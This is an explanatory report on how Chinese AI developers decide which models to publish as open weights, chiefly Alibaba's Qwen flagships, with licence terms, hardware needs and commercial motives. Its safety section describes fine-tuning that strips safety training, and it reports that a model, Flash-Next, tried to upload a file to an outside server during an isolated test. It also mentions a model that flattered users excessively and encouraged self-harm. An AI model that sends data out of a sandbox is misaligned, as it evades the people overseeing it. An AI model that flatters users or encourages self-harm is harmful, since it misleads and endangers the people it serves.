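# Why Chinese AI developers publish some models and keep others closed

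## What does a developer give up when it publishes a model's weights?

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, using vast amounts of text, until the program predicts and writes text well. The weights then hold most of what the model has learned, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model or change it. Some developers offer a closed model, keeping the weights on their own servers. People use it through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which other companies pay to use so that their software can send requests to the model and receive answers. Other developers release an open-weight model, posting the weights for anyone to download.

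Most large Chinese developers have a mixed portfolio, meaning that they publish some models and keep others closed. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond DeepSeek* that more than a dozen Chinese organisations release powerful models openly, from start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI to the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba. Yet for years Alibaba sold its best models, the Qwen-Max series, only as a hosted service, and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, still does so with the main models in its Doubao chatbot. Which models a developer publishes depends, at least in part, on what it gives up by publishing them.

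### The steps between closed and open

People often use "open source" loosely to include open-weight models, which may be released without their training data or much of their history. A strictly open-source model comes with enough code and information for outsiders to study how its developer made it. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, says in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that organisations should be cautious about models whose origins they cannot fully examine.

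A fully closed developer sells only hosted access. A less closed one hosts the model first and publishes the weights after a release delay, during which it is the only seller and can still withdraw the model. Some of these delays were short in 2026. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own platform on 16 July and published the weights eleven days later, according to the blog Interconnected. In October it launched an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to publish the weights by 4 November. They were on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, by 5 November, when TechNode published *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Alibaba (2026) put Qwen3.8-Max on its API on 3 August and scheduled the weights for the following week.

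Once the weights are published, releases differ in their licence, the legal terms that come with the file. A restrictive licence lets anyone download the weights but limits what some users may do with them. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 requires a company that sells access to language models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group revenue passes $20 million over any twelve months. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. Neither requirement applies to a company that uses the model only internally.

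The two common permissive licences, Apache 2.0 and the MIT License, let anyone use, modify and redistribute a model, including for profit, with few conditions. Apache 2.0 also expressly lets users use any of the developer's patented technology in the model, while the MIT License has no express patent permission. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0 in 2025, and DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT License.

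A developer can also publish a version of a model with fewer features than the one it sells. The downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max handles only text and always reasons at length before it answers. Alibaba's Qwen team offers image input, an option for quick answers and a set of built-in tools only in the hosted version.

These gradations matter a good deal to a business, but most make little difference to safety, since someone planning a crime is unlikely to obey a licence condition. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) therefore places the critical boundary at the moment the weights become public.

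### Why few people can run the largest models

Engineers measure a model's size by its number of parameters, which here means the same thing as weights. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Both use a "mixture of experts" design, which splits much of the model into small sub-networks called experts and sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of them. Qwen3.8-Max has 512 experts and uses eleven for each token, so processing a token involves about 95 billion parameters, or about 4 per cent of the total.

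The design saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need any of the experts and the operator has to keep all of them in memory. At two bytes per parameter, a common level of precision, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 5.6 terabytes. Moonshot published the model in a compressed format that uses about half a byte per parameter, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes. A good graphics card for a home computer has a few tens of gigabytes of memory, roughly a fiftieth of what the file needs. The *Kimi K3* set-up guide for vLLM, free software for serving models, gives a minimum of eight Nvidia GB300 processors, which are data-centre hardware, and recommends several machines for real traffic.

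Anyone may download such a model, but most people who use it will rent it from a company that hosts it. How much the developer gives up commercially depends largely on which company that is.

### The commercial loss

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, it is the only host and sets the price. Once it publishes them under a permissive licence, any cloud company can offer the same model for less and pay the developer nothing. Interconnected describes Chinese developers as having put themselves in this position, paying for the training while other companies collected part of the revenue.

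Moonshot is trying to recover some of that revenue through its licence for Kimi K3. Interconnected calls the $20 million limit "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it, and predicts that Moonshot will take a share of what the hosts earn. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven companies offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. Most of them charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens sent to the model and $15 per million tokens it produced. Publication therefore did not set off an immediate price war, but one day's prices are weak evidence about competition, and the agreements that the licence requires may have affected them.

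Publishing a model's weights also brings its developer computing power, customers and attention that it cannot easily buy. Three days after launching K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it had run out of computing power, and American export controls make it hard for Chinese companies to get more advanced chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets a developer draw on computing power that other companies have already built. Publication also reaches customers who would never send confidential data to a Chinese company's servers. Moonshot kept its first Kimi model closed, and according to Interconnected, the response was so poor that the company opened the later ones.

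What a developer gains and loses by publishing weights varies from firm to firm. Alibaba runs China's leading cloud business, so it has less need for others to host its models and more hosting revenue to lose. A start-up short of chips is in nearly the opposite position. Meinhardt and colleagues found that Chinese developers still depended on indirect income, hoping that users of a free model would buy other products. The researchers were uncertain whether this would pay in the long run.

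### The safety loss

A company that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who make them. It can also correct a model that turns out badly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI. After an update in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month, because it can't make them switch to a better version.

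The safeguards that come with published weights are weak. Developers often supply filters that screen requests and answers, but these are separate programs, and a user who runs the model can leave them off. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the weights themselves, but more training can reverse the change. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, reports that training on a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training. Researchers have also tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but others have defeated leading methods by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

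One competent team can strip the safeguards from a model and upload the result, so other would-be attackers don't need the skill to do it themselves. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have altered specifically to disable safeguards.

The largest models take so much hardware and expertise to run and retrain that Tse and colleagues expect the danger from them to come mainly from well-resourced actors. As hardware improves, more actors will presumably be able to run and retrain them. Tse and colleagues also concede that people have overridden the safeguards of closed models through paid fine-tuning services, which let customers train a hosted model further. But the host of a closed model can at least respond when it finds out.

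Publishing weights also benefits users and defenders. Outside researchers can examine the model's internal workings, check the developer's claims and test the model with the same attacks that criminals would use. Security teams can adapt it and run it on their own machines to find software flaws or respond to a break-in, without waiting for a supplier's permission. A hospital can run it on its own premises and keep patient records there. Speakers of languages that the developer neglected can train the model in them. Defenders and attackers get the same file, so which side benefits more depends on how well and how quickly each uses it.

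The two kinds of loss differ most in how long they last. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them afterwards. If someone finds a new way to get dangerous help from the model two years later, the developer can do little beyond warning people. It can do more to limit the commercial loss, by negotiating with hosts, keeping the best features for its own service and selling the next model closed. The exclusivity it gave up would not have lasted long anyway, since Moonshot itself replaced Kimi K3 with a better model after about three months.

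### Release thresholds

Nobody can reverse the publication of a model's weights, so a developer should set a rule for release in advance. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that developers should tie releases to concrete, testable safety criteria. One such criterion is a release threshold, the level of dangerous capability above which a developer would not publish a model's weights.

Suppose a developer gives each of its models the same hundred hacking tasks. If it announces that it will keep private any model that solves more than 60, it has a stated threshold. If it announces nothing, but publishes models that solve 30, 45 and 55 and withholds one that solves 80, an observer might infer an implicit threshold somewhere between 55 and 80. That inference holds only if the developer withheld the fourth model because it considered the model too dangerous, and not simply because it wanted to sell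 it.

A relative threshold is set by what other models can do. A developer might, for example, publish any model that solves no more hacking tasks than the best one already available. If the best available model solves 50 tasks this year and next year's best solves 70, the threshold rises from 50 to 70, although hacking has become no less harmful. The threshold may be stated or implicit, and its effect depends heavily on whether the developer compares its model with ones people can download or with closed ones, which their hosts still monitor.

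Relative thresholds are based on marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. If criminals can get the same help elsewhere, one more source of it changes little. But small increases in risk can add up to a large one, so Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each release. They also argue that the threshold should be lower for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, and that developers should test for the most a skilled attacker could get from the weights after retraining them.

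### Three explanations and their predictions

If commercial value decides what stays closed, developers should withhold the models that would lose them hosting revenue if published. That could include a fairly weak model if customers pay for it. Companies with large hosting businesses should keep more models closed than companies that need other companies' chips.

If capability explains the choice, each developer should keep its strongest models closed and publish the rest, regardless of how much revenue they earn. It might do so to stop rivals from building on its best work. It could then publish older flagships as newer ones overtook them.

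If developers decided by risk, they would withhold models that score high on tests of dangerous ability, such as hacking or help with biological weapons, even if those models earned little, and would publish harmless ones even if they earned a lot. They might also alter a model in order to publish it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before it released the weights. This method, called data filtering, keeps material on a dangerous subject out of training so that the model learns less of it.

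A developer's decision to keep its best model closed reveals little about which of the three reasons applies, because that model is often both its most profitable and its most dangerous. It is more informative when a developer publishes its top model, keeps a mediocre one closed, or removes a dangerous skill even though this somewhat lowers performance. Release delays are also ambiguous, since a few weeks of exclusive sales and a few weeks of safety testing look the same from outside. When Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model in 2026, it cited the risk of misuse and let vetted security partners test the model first, according to Tse and colleagues, some of whom are Z.ai staff.

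## Why has Alibaba's flagship been closed, then opened, then closed again?

Alibaba kept Qwen3.7-Max closed in May 2026, published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August and kept Qwen4-Max closed in November. The company ran the same cloud business throughout, so its reversals are a better test of the three explanations than a comparison between different firms would be.

The table lists the main releases. In the names, "B" stands for billions of parameters and "A" marks how many are active for each token, so Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion per token. Most of the dates come from the Qwen team's release list and Alibaba Cloud's catalogue of hosted models. The approximate dates for spring 2026 come from *Qwen3*, a page on the product-launch website Product Hunt, where dates are about a day later than Alibaba's own.

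| Date | Model | Parameters | Weights | Licence or access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2023 | Qwen-72B | 72 billion | Open | Tongyi Qianwen licence |
| 3 April 2024 | Earliest listed Qwen-Max version | – | Closed | API |
| 28 April 2024 | Qwen-Max-0428 | More than 110 billion | Closed | API, website and app |
| 25 January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | "Hundred-billion" scale | Closed | API |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | More than 1 trillion | Closed | API and Qwen Chat |
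| 16 February 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | Open | Download |
| By early April 2026 | Qwen3.5-Omni | – | Not on the list of open releases | – |
| About 2 April 2026 | Qwen3.6-Plus | – | Closed | Hosted |
| 16 April 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | Open | Download |
| About 21 April 2026 | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | – | Closed | Hosted |
| 22 April 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | Open | Download |
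| About 20 May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Undisclosed | Closed | API and Qwen Chat |
| 12 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max, text-only version | 2.4 trillion | Open | Qwen3.8-Max License |
| 14 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| 26 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion | Open | Qwen Community License 1.0 |
| 16 November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion, plus a 328-billion lookup table | Closed | API and Alibaba's apps |

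### Closed at the top from the beginning

Alibaba has withheld its largest model since the first generation. When the Qwen team introduced the series in late 2023, it had built models in five sizes and published four, from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. It described the largest only as proprietary.

Alibaba has used the Max name since at least April 2024. Alibaba Cloud's catalogue has three versions older than Qwen2.5-Max, the January 2025 model from which *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, dates the line. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, from the same publisher, dates the closed top models from late 2025. Alibaba has published the weights of only one Max model, Qwen3.8-Max, though Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max flagship AI model without open weights*, contrasts Qwen4-Max with "earlier Qwen flagships" as though Alibaba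 had opened those.

Alibaba ran two lines of models at the same time, one open and one of larger, closed Max models, according to Tencent Tech's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*. Some of the confusion arises because writers have used "flagship" for the top model of either line.

Alibaba explained why it opened the smaller models. The trade publication EC MEA quotes the company as calling an open-source ecosystem "critical" to the development of language models and applications. *Alibaba Cloud Makes More LLMs Available to Support Open-Source Community*, on Alibaba's news site Alizila, gives the aim of building "the most open cloud in the AI era". The reason is at least partly commercial, since people who build on a free model need servers, which Alibaba rents out. The company's launch posts for the closed models of 2024 and 2025 don't explain why it kept the weights private.

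The 2024 post shows that Qwen's closed and open models performed almost equally well. It compared Qwen-Max-0428 with Qwen's largest open model, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat. On MT-Bench, a test that scores conversations out of ten, the closed model scored 8.96 and the open one 8.88. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers, their ratings were 1186 and 1172, a gap at which the better model would win about 52 per cent of the time. Alibaba can hardly have considered one of these models dangerous and the other safe. It withheld the better one, as the capability explanation predicts, but that model was only slightly better.

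The licences on Alibaba's open models also varied with model size. Under the 2023 licence, companies had to apply for permission if their products had more than 100 million monthly users, according to an article on the Chinese business website Huxiu (*开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了*, 2026). In June 2024, Alibaba moved most of its Qwen2 models to Apache 2.0 but left the largest, Qwen2-72B, under the older terms (Willison, 2024).

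Alibaba kept to this division as the models grew. It gave the size of Qwen2.5-Max only as "hundred-billion parameter scale" in Alibaba Cloud's *qwen-max*. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Max*, Qwen3-Max had more than one trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens of text. Customers could use it only through the API or the Qwen Chat website, but at the same time Alibaba published the weights of smaller models that could handle images and sound.

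### Fewer open models in spring 2026

On 16 February Alibaba published Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, and by 2 March it had added seven smaller models, the smallest with 0.8 billion parameters.

Soon afterwards Lin Junyang, the Qwen team's technical lead, abruptly resigned, and four colleagues reportedly followed him. He had complained in January that meeting delivery demands was stretching the team thin. Alibaba responded by having senior management supervise Qwen more closely and by promising more investment.

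The next generation was less open. Alibaba kept Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview closed and published only two models, with 27 billion and 35 billion parameters. Qwen3.5-Omni, a model for voice and video, is also missing from the team's list of open releases, although its predecessor Qwen3-Omni was open. In May, Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max, also closed, at $2.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens. It also began charging for Qwen Code, a programming assistant that people could previously use for free.

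Alibaba's Max line had never been open, but the company had stopped publishing models in the middle of its range. Its largest open model had 397 billion parameters in the 3.5 generation and 35 billion in the 3.6 generation. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* describes all this as a shift from open to closed models, which fits the mid-range models but not the Max line.

Alibaba may have had a technical reason to keep Qwen3.6-Max-Preview closed. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-Max-Preview* describes the model as "still under active development", and a developer may reasonably not want unfinished weights to circulate forever. But Alibaba also kept the weights of Qwen3.7-Max private, although that model was a finished product.

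DeepLearning.AI inferred in its article that Alibaba now wanted its best models to earn revenue, even if fewer people used them. This is a guess about motive, but Alibaba's public targets support it. In May, Alibaba Cloud repeated chief executive Eddie Wu's forecast that annual recurring revenue from its platform for models and applications would pass 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) in the June quarter. That target gives Alibaba an obvious reason to charge for a coding tool and to avoid giving other hosts a model that customers would pay for. Lin's departure may have made the change easier, though Alibaba had kept its Max models closed while he was there.

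### August 2026: the first open Max model

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July. According to Fortune (2026), the model attracted more attention worldwide than any Chinese model since DeepSeek's R1. Days after the launch, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and it opened the Qwen model's API on 3 August.

Reports differ on when Alibaba released the weights of its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max. Tencent Tech gives 13 August, while *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* puts the release within a week of the model's unveiling on 2 August. Alibaba's own list gives 12 August, ten days after the unveiling, and 14 August for the smaller Qwen3.8-27B.

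Why did Alibaba open a Max model after more than two years? The Qwen team's model card, the page that accompanies the download, stresses that this was the first time and mentions the "widespread community adoption" of earlier open models. That is the nearest thing to a reason on the page. Other people have supplied several:

- Lv (2026), in *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*, says that DeepSeek and other Chinese firms had shown that cheap, open models could win market share. On this reading Alibaba gave up some API profit for influence over the software that people would build around AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves.
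- Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*, writing for the state-run Global Times, describes the aim as reducing costs and removing barriers for developers.
- Willison passes on another commentator's theory that a recent speech by Xi Jinping, China's president, influenced the decision. Xi had called for the country to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing".

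Lv's account fits the timing best. While Alibaba's best models stayed closed, Moonshot and Z.ai had been trading the lead among open models. Kimi K3 then drew worldwide attention, and a second closed flagship would probably have drawn less. Xi's speech may have helped, but only its timing supports that theory, which doesn't easily explain why Alibaba closed its next flagship in November, when no change in official encouragement had been reported.

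Alibaba's decisions to open or close its flagship don't appear to be based on risk. It published its strongest model to date nine days after the model went on sale. Alibaba may have tested the model and found the danger acceptable, but nothing on the model card suggests that a safety finding led to the release.

### What Alibaba held back in August

The version of Qwen3.8-Max that Alibaba released for download is more limited than the hosted version it sells. It lacks image and video input, and by default it accepts 262,144 tokens at once instead of a million, although users can extend this to about a million. The Qwen team also recommends the paid API on the download page.

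Alibaba trained Qwen3.8-Max on text and images together from the start, and it advertises the model's ability to look at its own output, such as a web page it has written, and correct what looks wrong. The downloadable weights don't accept images, so companies that use them lose this ability. Yet Alibaba left image and video input in Qwen3.8-27B, which anyone can use under Apache 2.0, so it evidently doesn't consider these abilities too dangerous to publish in general. They might conceivably add more risk to a stronger model, but a simpler explanation is that Alibaba wanted to give customers a reason to pay for the hosted version. Tencent Tech reads it this way too, and notes that keeping the enhanced version in the cloud has become common among Chinese developers.

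The licence points in the same direction. As Tencent Tech and Huxiu describe it, the Qwen3.8-Max License lets people use, modify, host and even sell what they make from the model, subject to two limits:

- A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the model's name.
- A company needs a separate licence from Qwen before commercial use if it runs a "Model-as-a-Service" or "AI Work Assistant" business and its group revenue exceeds $50 million over any twelve consecutive months.

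"Model-as-a-Service" means selling access to a model, as cloud companies do. "AI Work Assistant" covers mainly programming and office software. The licence gives Alibaba's own Qoder, for programmers, and QwenWork, for office tasks, as examples, and explicitly excludes more specialised products such as translation tools and shopping assistants. A company that uses the model only internally is also exempt.

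The $50 million limit applies to a company's total revenue, including that of its affiliates, however little the model itself earns. A start-up that makes $40 million a year entirely from a coding assistant built on Qwen needs no extra permission, but an industrial group with $10 billion in sales needs it before selling its first subscription to a similar assistant. Huxiu notes that SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of model access, had total revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025. In China, the limit therefore mostly restricts large cloud companies, including Alibaba's direct competitors.

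Kimi K3's licence has a lower revenue limit, $20 million, but covers only companies that sell access to models. Alibaba's licence also protects Alibaba's own applications. Huxiu interprets this to mean that Alibaba is happy for others to build most things with Qwen but does not want a large company to use the flagship to compete with Qoder without paying.

eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) goes further and treats the pair of models as a sales funnel. Developers start with the small free model, grow, move to the large one and eventually pay Alibaba. That probably overstates the reach of the licence. A hospital group or a game studio could grow far beyond $50 million and never owe anything, because it sells neither model access nor a work assistant.

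Two weeks later, on 26 August, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an experimental model with an early version of the Qwen4 design, under a stricter licence. The model has 125B parameters (Constantin, 2026, *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*), roughly a twentieth as many as Qwen3.8-Max. Huxiu reports that any company in the two restricted businesses must get permission before using it commercially, however small its revenue. A wish to control who competes with Alibaba's services explains the stricter terms, especially if the company was already thinking about how to sell the next generation. Neither capability nor danger explains why a much smaller model should have them.

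### November 2026: Qwen4-Max

Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November and put it on general sale five days later, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). The main body of the model has 2.4 trillion parameters, the same as its predecessor. Park's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026) adds that it uses 71 billion of them for each token, down from 95 billion. A separate table of 328 billion parameters stores information about short sequences of tokens, which the model can look up with little extra computation.

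Alibaba charges a quarter less for the new model than for Qwen3.8-Max: a million tokens cost $1.50 as input and $4.50 as output. Qwen4-Max also needs fewer tokens for the same work, so the average cost per task on Work360, Alibaba's internal test of office tasks, fell from $4.43 to $1.67.

Qwen4-Max is available only through Alibaba's API and its own applications. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) confirms that the company did not publish the weights but promised smaller versions soon. According to Park, Alibaba wrote in its launch post that these would be open models from the same family, trained with the same generation of methods. Alibaba gave no sizes or dates, and it didn't mention the weights of Qwen4-Max or explain why it was withholding them.

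CFi's *阿里巴巴电话会：正使用自研芯片训练下一代新模型，AI产品年化收入已超过100亿美元* (2026) has the opening remarks from Alibaba's call with investors on 19 November, three days after the launch. Wu did not discuss open weights in them. He reported that AI products had brought in 17.9 billion yuan in the quarter, an annual rate of more than $10 billion, and made up 49 per cent of the cloud unit's recurring revenue from outside customers. He also praised Qwen4-Max and said that QwenWork, released in August, had quickly become a leading assistant for businesses.

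Wu came closest to the subject later in the call, when he said that models and applications would develop together, and that an application without a distinctive, stronger model of its own might struggle to keep its users (Chen, 2026, *阿里巴巴吴泳铭：倘若多个应用底层都使用相同模型，应用本身可替代性非常高*). If several applications ran on the same model, he said, customers could easily replace one with another.

Wu was talking about whether models or applications would matter more, so this is not a stated reason for closing Qwen4-Max, though it would be a good one. If Alibaba published the weights, a competitor could build an office assistant with the same model that QwenWork uses. The August licence included a condition meant to prevent this. Keeping the weights private prevents it without Alibaba having to find and pursue companies that break the terms.

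### What changed between August and November

Competition from strong open models may not fully explain why Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max in August but kept Qwen4-Max closed in November. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 about two weeks before the first release and those of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than two weeks before the second. Alibaba may have felt less pressure the second time because it had already shown that it could release a very large open model, and it could keep developers interested by promising smaller ones.

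Alibaba may have closed Qwen4-Max to protect its design, a motive that has little to do with hosting revenue. Qwen3.8-Max was a much larger version of a design that Alibaba had already published with Qwen3.5, so its weights gave rivals little new engineering to study. Besides the lookup table, Qwen4-Max has a new method for finding the relevant parts of a long text and new connections between its layers. Park notes that Alibaba described these only in outline and did not publish the detailed equations. However, Alibaba had already released an early form of the design in Flash-Next, so protecting it is only a partial reason for secrecy.

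Alibaba published Flash-Next, a working model with the Qwen4 design, two weeks after opening Qwen3.8-Max in August, so it must have been well advanced with the next generation when it decided to open the old one. It was publishing a flagship that it expected to replace soon, and did replace after about three months. The capability explanation fits this decision better if Alibaba was protecting the model it had in development rather than the best model it had on sale, which it published.

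Alibaba's applications became more important over the same months. QwenWork was new in August, and by November Alibaba was selling a special version to online merchants. Apple was due to launch AI features that use Qwen in China in December. Each product like these makes an exclusive model more valuable. The effect on hosting is less clear, because Wu expected demand for computing power to exceed supply for several years, and a cloud company that can't serve every customer loses less when some go to another host. The applications therefore explain the closure better than rental income from the model alone. The price cut also suggests that Alibaba didn't close the model simply to charge more for each token.

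Safety concerns had grown too. Stan reports that in October the Canadian AI company Cohere said Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. For Qwen4-Max, Alibaba removed training data meant to improve attack skills and added safety training on weapons. These measures are weak evidence that Alibaba closed the model out of caution, because they should make the weights safer to publish. Moonshot had used data filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro and then released it, and Alibaba has not said that Qwen4-Max was still too dangerous after the changes.

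Commercial value therefore best explains the November closure, and it also fits the charges and closures of the spring. It explains the details of the August release, such as the missing image input and the protection for Qoder, better than it explains the decision to publish at all. To explain that decision, one has to assume that Alibaba wanted attention and developers more than exclusive control of a model it would soon replace. This is plausible, but an explanation that covers both opening and closing can be made to fit almost any decision, and Alibaba has not said how it weighed these aims.

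The November closure may be a delay rather than a reversal. Alibaba has not ruled out publishing Qwen4-Max, and might do so once a successor is ready. In August, however, it announced the release of the weights on the day the API opened, while this time it has promised to publish only the smaller models.

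## How do ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent divide their models?

In late 2026, ByteDance's flagship model is closed and Tencent's is open, while Baidu has published a new model much smaller than its largest closed one. All three companies build models into products with very large audiences. ByteDance runs the Doubao chatbot, Baidu a leading search engine, and Tencent the Yuanbao chatbot and several office and programming tools. Each also sells models through its own cloud. If Alibaba's Eddie Wu is right that an application needs a distinctive model to keep its users, these products give all three companies good reason to keep their best models closed.

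The table lists their main language models since 2025. Baidu calls its models ERNIE, and Tencent has shortened the name Hunyuan to Hy.

| Company | Date | Model | Parameters | Weights | Licence or access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | April 2025 | UI-TARS-1.5 | 7 billion | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| ByteDance | May 2025 | Seed-Coder | 8 billion | Open | MIT |
| ByteDance | August 2025 | Seed-OSS | 36 billion | Open | Apache 2.0 |
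| ByteDance | October 2025 | Ouro (four models) | 1.4 or 2.6 billion | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| ByteDance | 23 June 2026 | Seed 2.1 | Undisclosed | Closed | Hosted |
| Baidu | 30 June 2025 | ERNIE 4.5 (ten models) | 0.3 to 424 billion | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| Baidu | 22 January 2026 | ERNIE 5.0 | 2.4 trillion | Closed | App, website and cloud |
| Baidu | 9 May 2026 | ERNIE 5.1 | – | Closed | Hosted |
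| Baidu | 5 November 2026 | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base | 280 billion | Open | Download |
| Baidu | 24 November 2026 | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview | 280 billion | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| Tencent | 6 July 2026 | Hy3 | 295 billion | Open | Download |
| Tencent | 19 November 2026 | Hy4 flash | – | Open | Download |
| Tencent | 20 November 2026 | Hy4 | 770 billion | Open | Apache 2.0 |

### ByteDance publishes small models and research

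ByteDance's AI division, Seed, makes the models that run Doubao and that other companies rent through the cloud service Volcano Engine. It launched Seed 2.1 in June 2026. According to a headline in DoNews' *视频生成大模型 Seedance 2.5 将于 7 月初发布* (2026), the model matches OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three areas. ByteDance has not published the model's weights.

Seed's published models are much smaller, and most have a narrow purpose. Seed-Coder writes computer programs. UI-TARS-1.5 takes a screenshot and produces the clicks and keystrokes needed to carry out a task. Ouro is an experimental design that runs each token through the same layers several times, rather than once through a long stack of layers as an ordinary model does. This adds computation without adding weights. According to Wang (2026), in *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！*, ByteDance published four small versions to show that the design works.

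Seed-OSS is the only one of these that resembles a flagship, since it is a general language model. Its 36 billion parameters take up about 18 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each, which fits on a good home graphics card. It was already ten months old when ByteDance launched Seed 2.1. In a December 2026 talk, Zhu Wenjia, who leads the later stages of training at Seed, mentioned it as a model that ByteDance had pre-trained on Chinese chips.

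ByteDance has not said how large Seed 2.1 is, but TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) describes its early discussions of a model about 140 times the size of Seed-OSS. Zhu said in his December talk that small models may do well on everyday tasks but reach their limit sooner on rare ones. By that reasoning, Seed-OSS can't replace the hosted flagship for a customer who needs help with difficult work.

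ByteDance shares its research more freely. In 2024 it published VeRL, a software framework that many other developers now use for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Late that year Seed proposed Hyper-Connections, a way of widening the channels that carry information between a model's layers. DeepSeek developed the idea further and built it into its V4 models. *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (Deng and Zhang, 2026) mentions reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a design similar to Ouro's.

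ByteDance would be unlikely to have published these releases if it mainly wanted to stop rivals from learning its methods. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the company as opening selected "high value components" while competing through its products and the enormous scale of their use. That is an outsider's description, but the releases fit it well.

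### Doubao and the models behind it

Doubao passed 100 million daily users in December 2025, according to Hugging Face. By August 2026 it had 382 million monthly users, a figure given by the business publication Zimubang (2026), in *张一鸣反对梁文锋*. The two numbers count different things, so they don't show how fast the app grew. Doubao also had more monthly users than any other Chinese AI app in September, according to data from the research firm QuestMobile that Tian (2026) cites in *小K快评：张一鸣的“差距说”，到底差在哪里？*

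ByteDance shapes its models around these products. In August 2026 it reportedly created separate Seed departments for work and for chat. Both handle post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions and suits a product. The work department trains models for business features in Doubao and a sister product, Dola, while the chat department trains them for conversation with consumers.

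Zimubang gives two reasons why closed models suit this arrangement. ByteDance can develop the model and the applications together, on its own schedule. It also uses people's conversations with Doubao for further training by default, whereas DeepSeek gets no such data from companies that run its models on their own machines.

Neither advantage strictly requires closed weights. If ByteDance published the model behind Doubao, it would still own the app and collect users' conversations there. It would lose data only from users who moved to a copy of the model elsewhere. Most people who chat with Doubao on a phone are unlikely to do that, but business customers might, because cloud companies would offer them the same model.

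ByteDance's total AI revenue overstates what the company would put at risk by publishing a language model. Zimubang puts that revenue at a reported $4 billion a year, about ten times DeepSeek's, from sources that include Volcano Engine, subscriptions and office software. But most of the recent growth came from renting out processors and from the video model Seedance, and ByteDance would keep both businesses after publication.

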